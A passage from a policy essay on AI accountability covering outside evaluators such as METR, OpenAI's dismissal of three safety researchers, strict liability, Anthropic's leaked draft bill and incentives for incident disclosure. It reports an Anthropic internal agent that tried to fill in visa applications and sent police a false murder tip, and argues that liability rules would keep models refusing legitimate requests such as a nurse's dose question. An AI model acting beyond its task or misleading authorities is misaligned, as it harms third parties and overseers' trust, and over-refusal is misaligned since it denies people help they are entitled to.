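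Evaluators also lack an agreed standard. Gap's auditors worked from a detailed list of violations, whereas Cotra complains that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, than certify that a company complies with its own policy. Given Wijen's findings on rigid rules in fields where results are hard to measure, a checklist is probably premature. But without an agreed standard, a developer can't clearly fail an evaluation.

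### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who spends six days or eleven weeks at a company depends on employees to explain what the documents mean and which ones to ask for. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group.

A week later, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied the accusation in an open letter. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company did not explain what the researchers had done.

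Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three because they put safety before its near-term interests.

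Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent. Both accounts may be partly true, since a researcher could break a rule about confidential material while doing valuable safety work. OpenAI needs some rules of this kind, especially if it gives outside evaluators access.

The effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the letter says former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI. The three no longer work there, so they may be overestimating the fear. But an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to a dismissal has good reason to say less in the next one. Fear could therefore keep employees quiet without the coaching that factory managers had to give their workers. The dispute did not end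 all cooperation, since METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter.

### Strict liability

Even a well-informed evaluator can't make a developer act on a bad result. Gap's suppliers improved only once they could lose Gap's orders by failing an audit. METR buys nothing from Anthropic, so it has no orders to withdraw. A government could create a similar threat by making developers pay for the harm their models do.

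Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas under ordinary negligence law it usually pays only if it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, however good the cage was.

In a hypothetical case, a developer could spend $5 million on internal monitoring that would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. Under a negligence rule, a developer that already does what courts consider reasonable wouldn't have to pay for the accident, so it would save nothing by buying the monitoring. Under strict liability, it would save $10 million on average, so it would buy the monitoring.

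Strict liability also rewards hidden work, because a company pays for an accident whether or not it was careful. It therefore gains from anything that prevents accidents, even if no judge or journalist learns of it. In the multitask model, this would be like giving hidden work more credit. When a court has to decide whether a company was careful, however, it will look at what it can observe, such as written policies and common industry practice. That can encourage the same emphasis on visible work as public blame does.

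Liability creates this incentive only if the developer can pay the damages and victims can trace the harm to its model. A developer with only $300 million would save $3 million on average by monitoring, so it would not spend the $5 million to do it. Character.AI, which families had sued over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. If victims could trace the harm in only one case out of four, even a rich developer would save just $2.5 million. Courts could correct for that by quadrupling the damages, but then more developers would be unable to pay.

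Kahn lists three downsides of strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer can't monitor or recall a model whose weights it has published, so it would probably stop publishing weights if it had to pay for all the harm strangers did with them. Researchers and small companies would then lose models they can inspect and run cheaply. The developer doesn't collect these benefits to other people, and supporters of strict liability would overlook them if they argued that a developer that can't pay for the harm its model does shouldn't release it.

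Customers can be worse off when a developer is held responsible for mistakes it doesn't control. Suppose a developer sells its model to a company that makes software for hospitals. If the developer must pay for mistakes that the software company could have prevented, it may prefer to sell hospital software itself. Hospitals might then get a safer product, because blame seems to produce more precise repairs when one company runs both the model and the product. But they would also have fewer suppliers, and there would be no separate deployer to notice the developer's mistakes. Contracts that make the deployer pay for its own errors could reduce the problem, if the deployer has the money.

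Strict liability could also make over-refusal worse. A developer would have to pay damages if its model helped someone poison a relative, but would probably pay nothing if the model refused to tell a nurse about a safe dose, because the nurse is unlikely to sue. A developer that minimised its legal costs would therefore still train its models to refuse too often.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Governments can also require evaluation by law. On 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced METR's new access, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

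Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, so lenient firms could enter the business and developers could hire them. Requiring licences would probably help less than taking the choice of evaluator away from developers and having someone check the evaluators' work. In Gujarat, the risk of losing their licences did not keep auditors honest.

Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from officials who dislike them, which is a reasonable concern when politics may already influence which AI companies states sue. But imminent risk is very hard to prove for dangers that have never occurred. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not say whether the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. When the evidence was uncertain, the public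 would bear the risk, whereas nuclear regulation puts the burden on the company by making it show that its plant is safe enough to license.

The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. A new clause on state laws would not by itself make it easier for the government to block a dangerous model.

### What developers may fear from disclosure

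Developers have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. Disclosure might reveal their methods to rivals and their weaknesses to attackers, and lawyers might quote their admissions in court. A company that reports its failures may also look worse than one that never checked for them, just as Bangladeshi factories with better safety committees recorded slightly more injuries.

Secrecy harms safety as well as the public's knowledge. Cotra points out that developers find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately with competitors, so they learn how other companies monitor and train their models mostly from what those companies publish. When a developer redacts its mistakes, others are more likely to repeat them.

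A duty to disclose can help, but its wording matters. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither had any real effect. Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only just found them in its records. Kahn reports that the White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately and to help the organisations affected.

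An order that covers known incidents is hardest on the companies that look for them, because a developer that searches millions of old transcripts will find more to report than one that doesn't. Requiring developers to search their records, and having an outsider check the search, would reduce the advantage of not looking.

Penalties for concealment need to be large to work. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer *C* in lawsuits and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a chance *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and then it pays *C* plus a penalty *P* for the concealment. A developer that thinks only about money will disclose if

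*C* < *q*(*C* + *P*)

which is the same as

*P* > *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If disclosure costs $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $40 million to deter it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework. Strict liability would raise the cost of disclosure, so it would also require a larger penalty for concealment. Regulators could instead lower the cost of disclosure by being lenient with companies that report promptly, although victims might reasonably object to leniency at their expense.

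Outside evaluators can reduce the penalty needed. If METR's presence raised the chance of discovery to 60%, about $7 million would be enough. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and developers are less likely to invite an honest evaluator when its findings could cost them more. A government that wants both heavy penalties and outside evaluators would probably have to require developers to admit the evaluators, as Cambodia requires its clothing exporters to admit factory inspectors.
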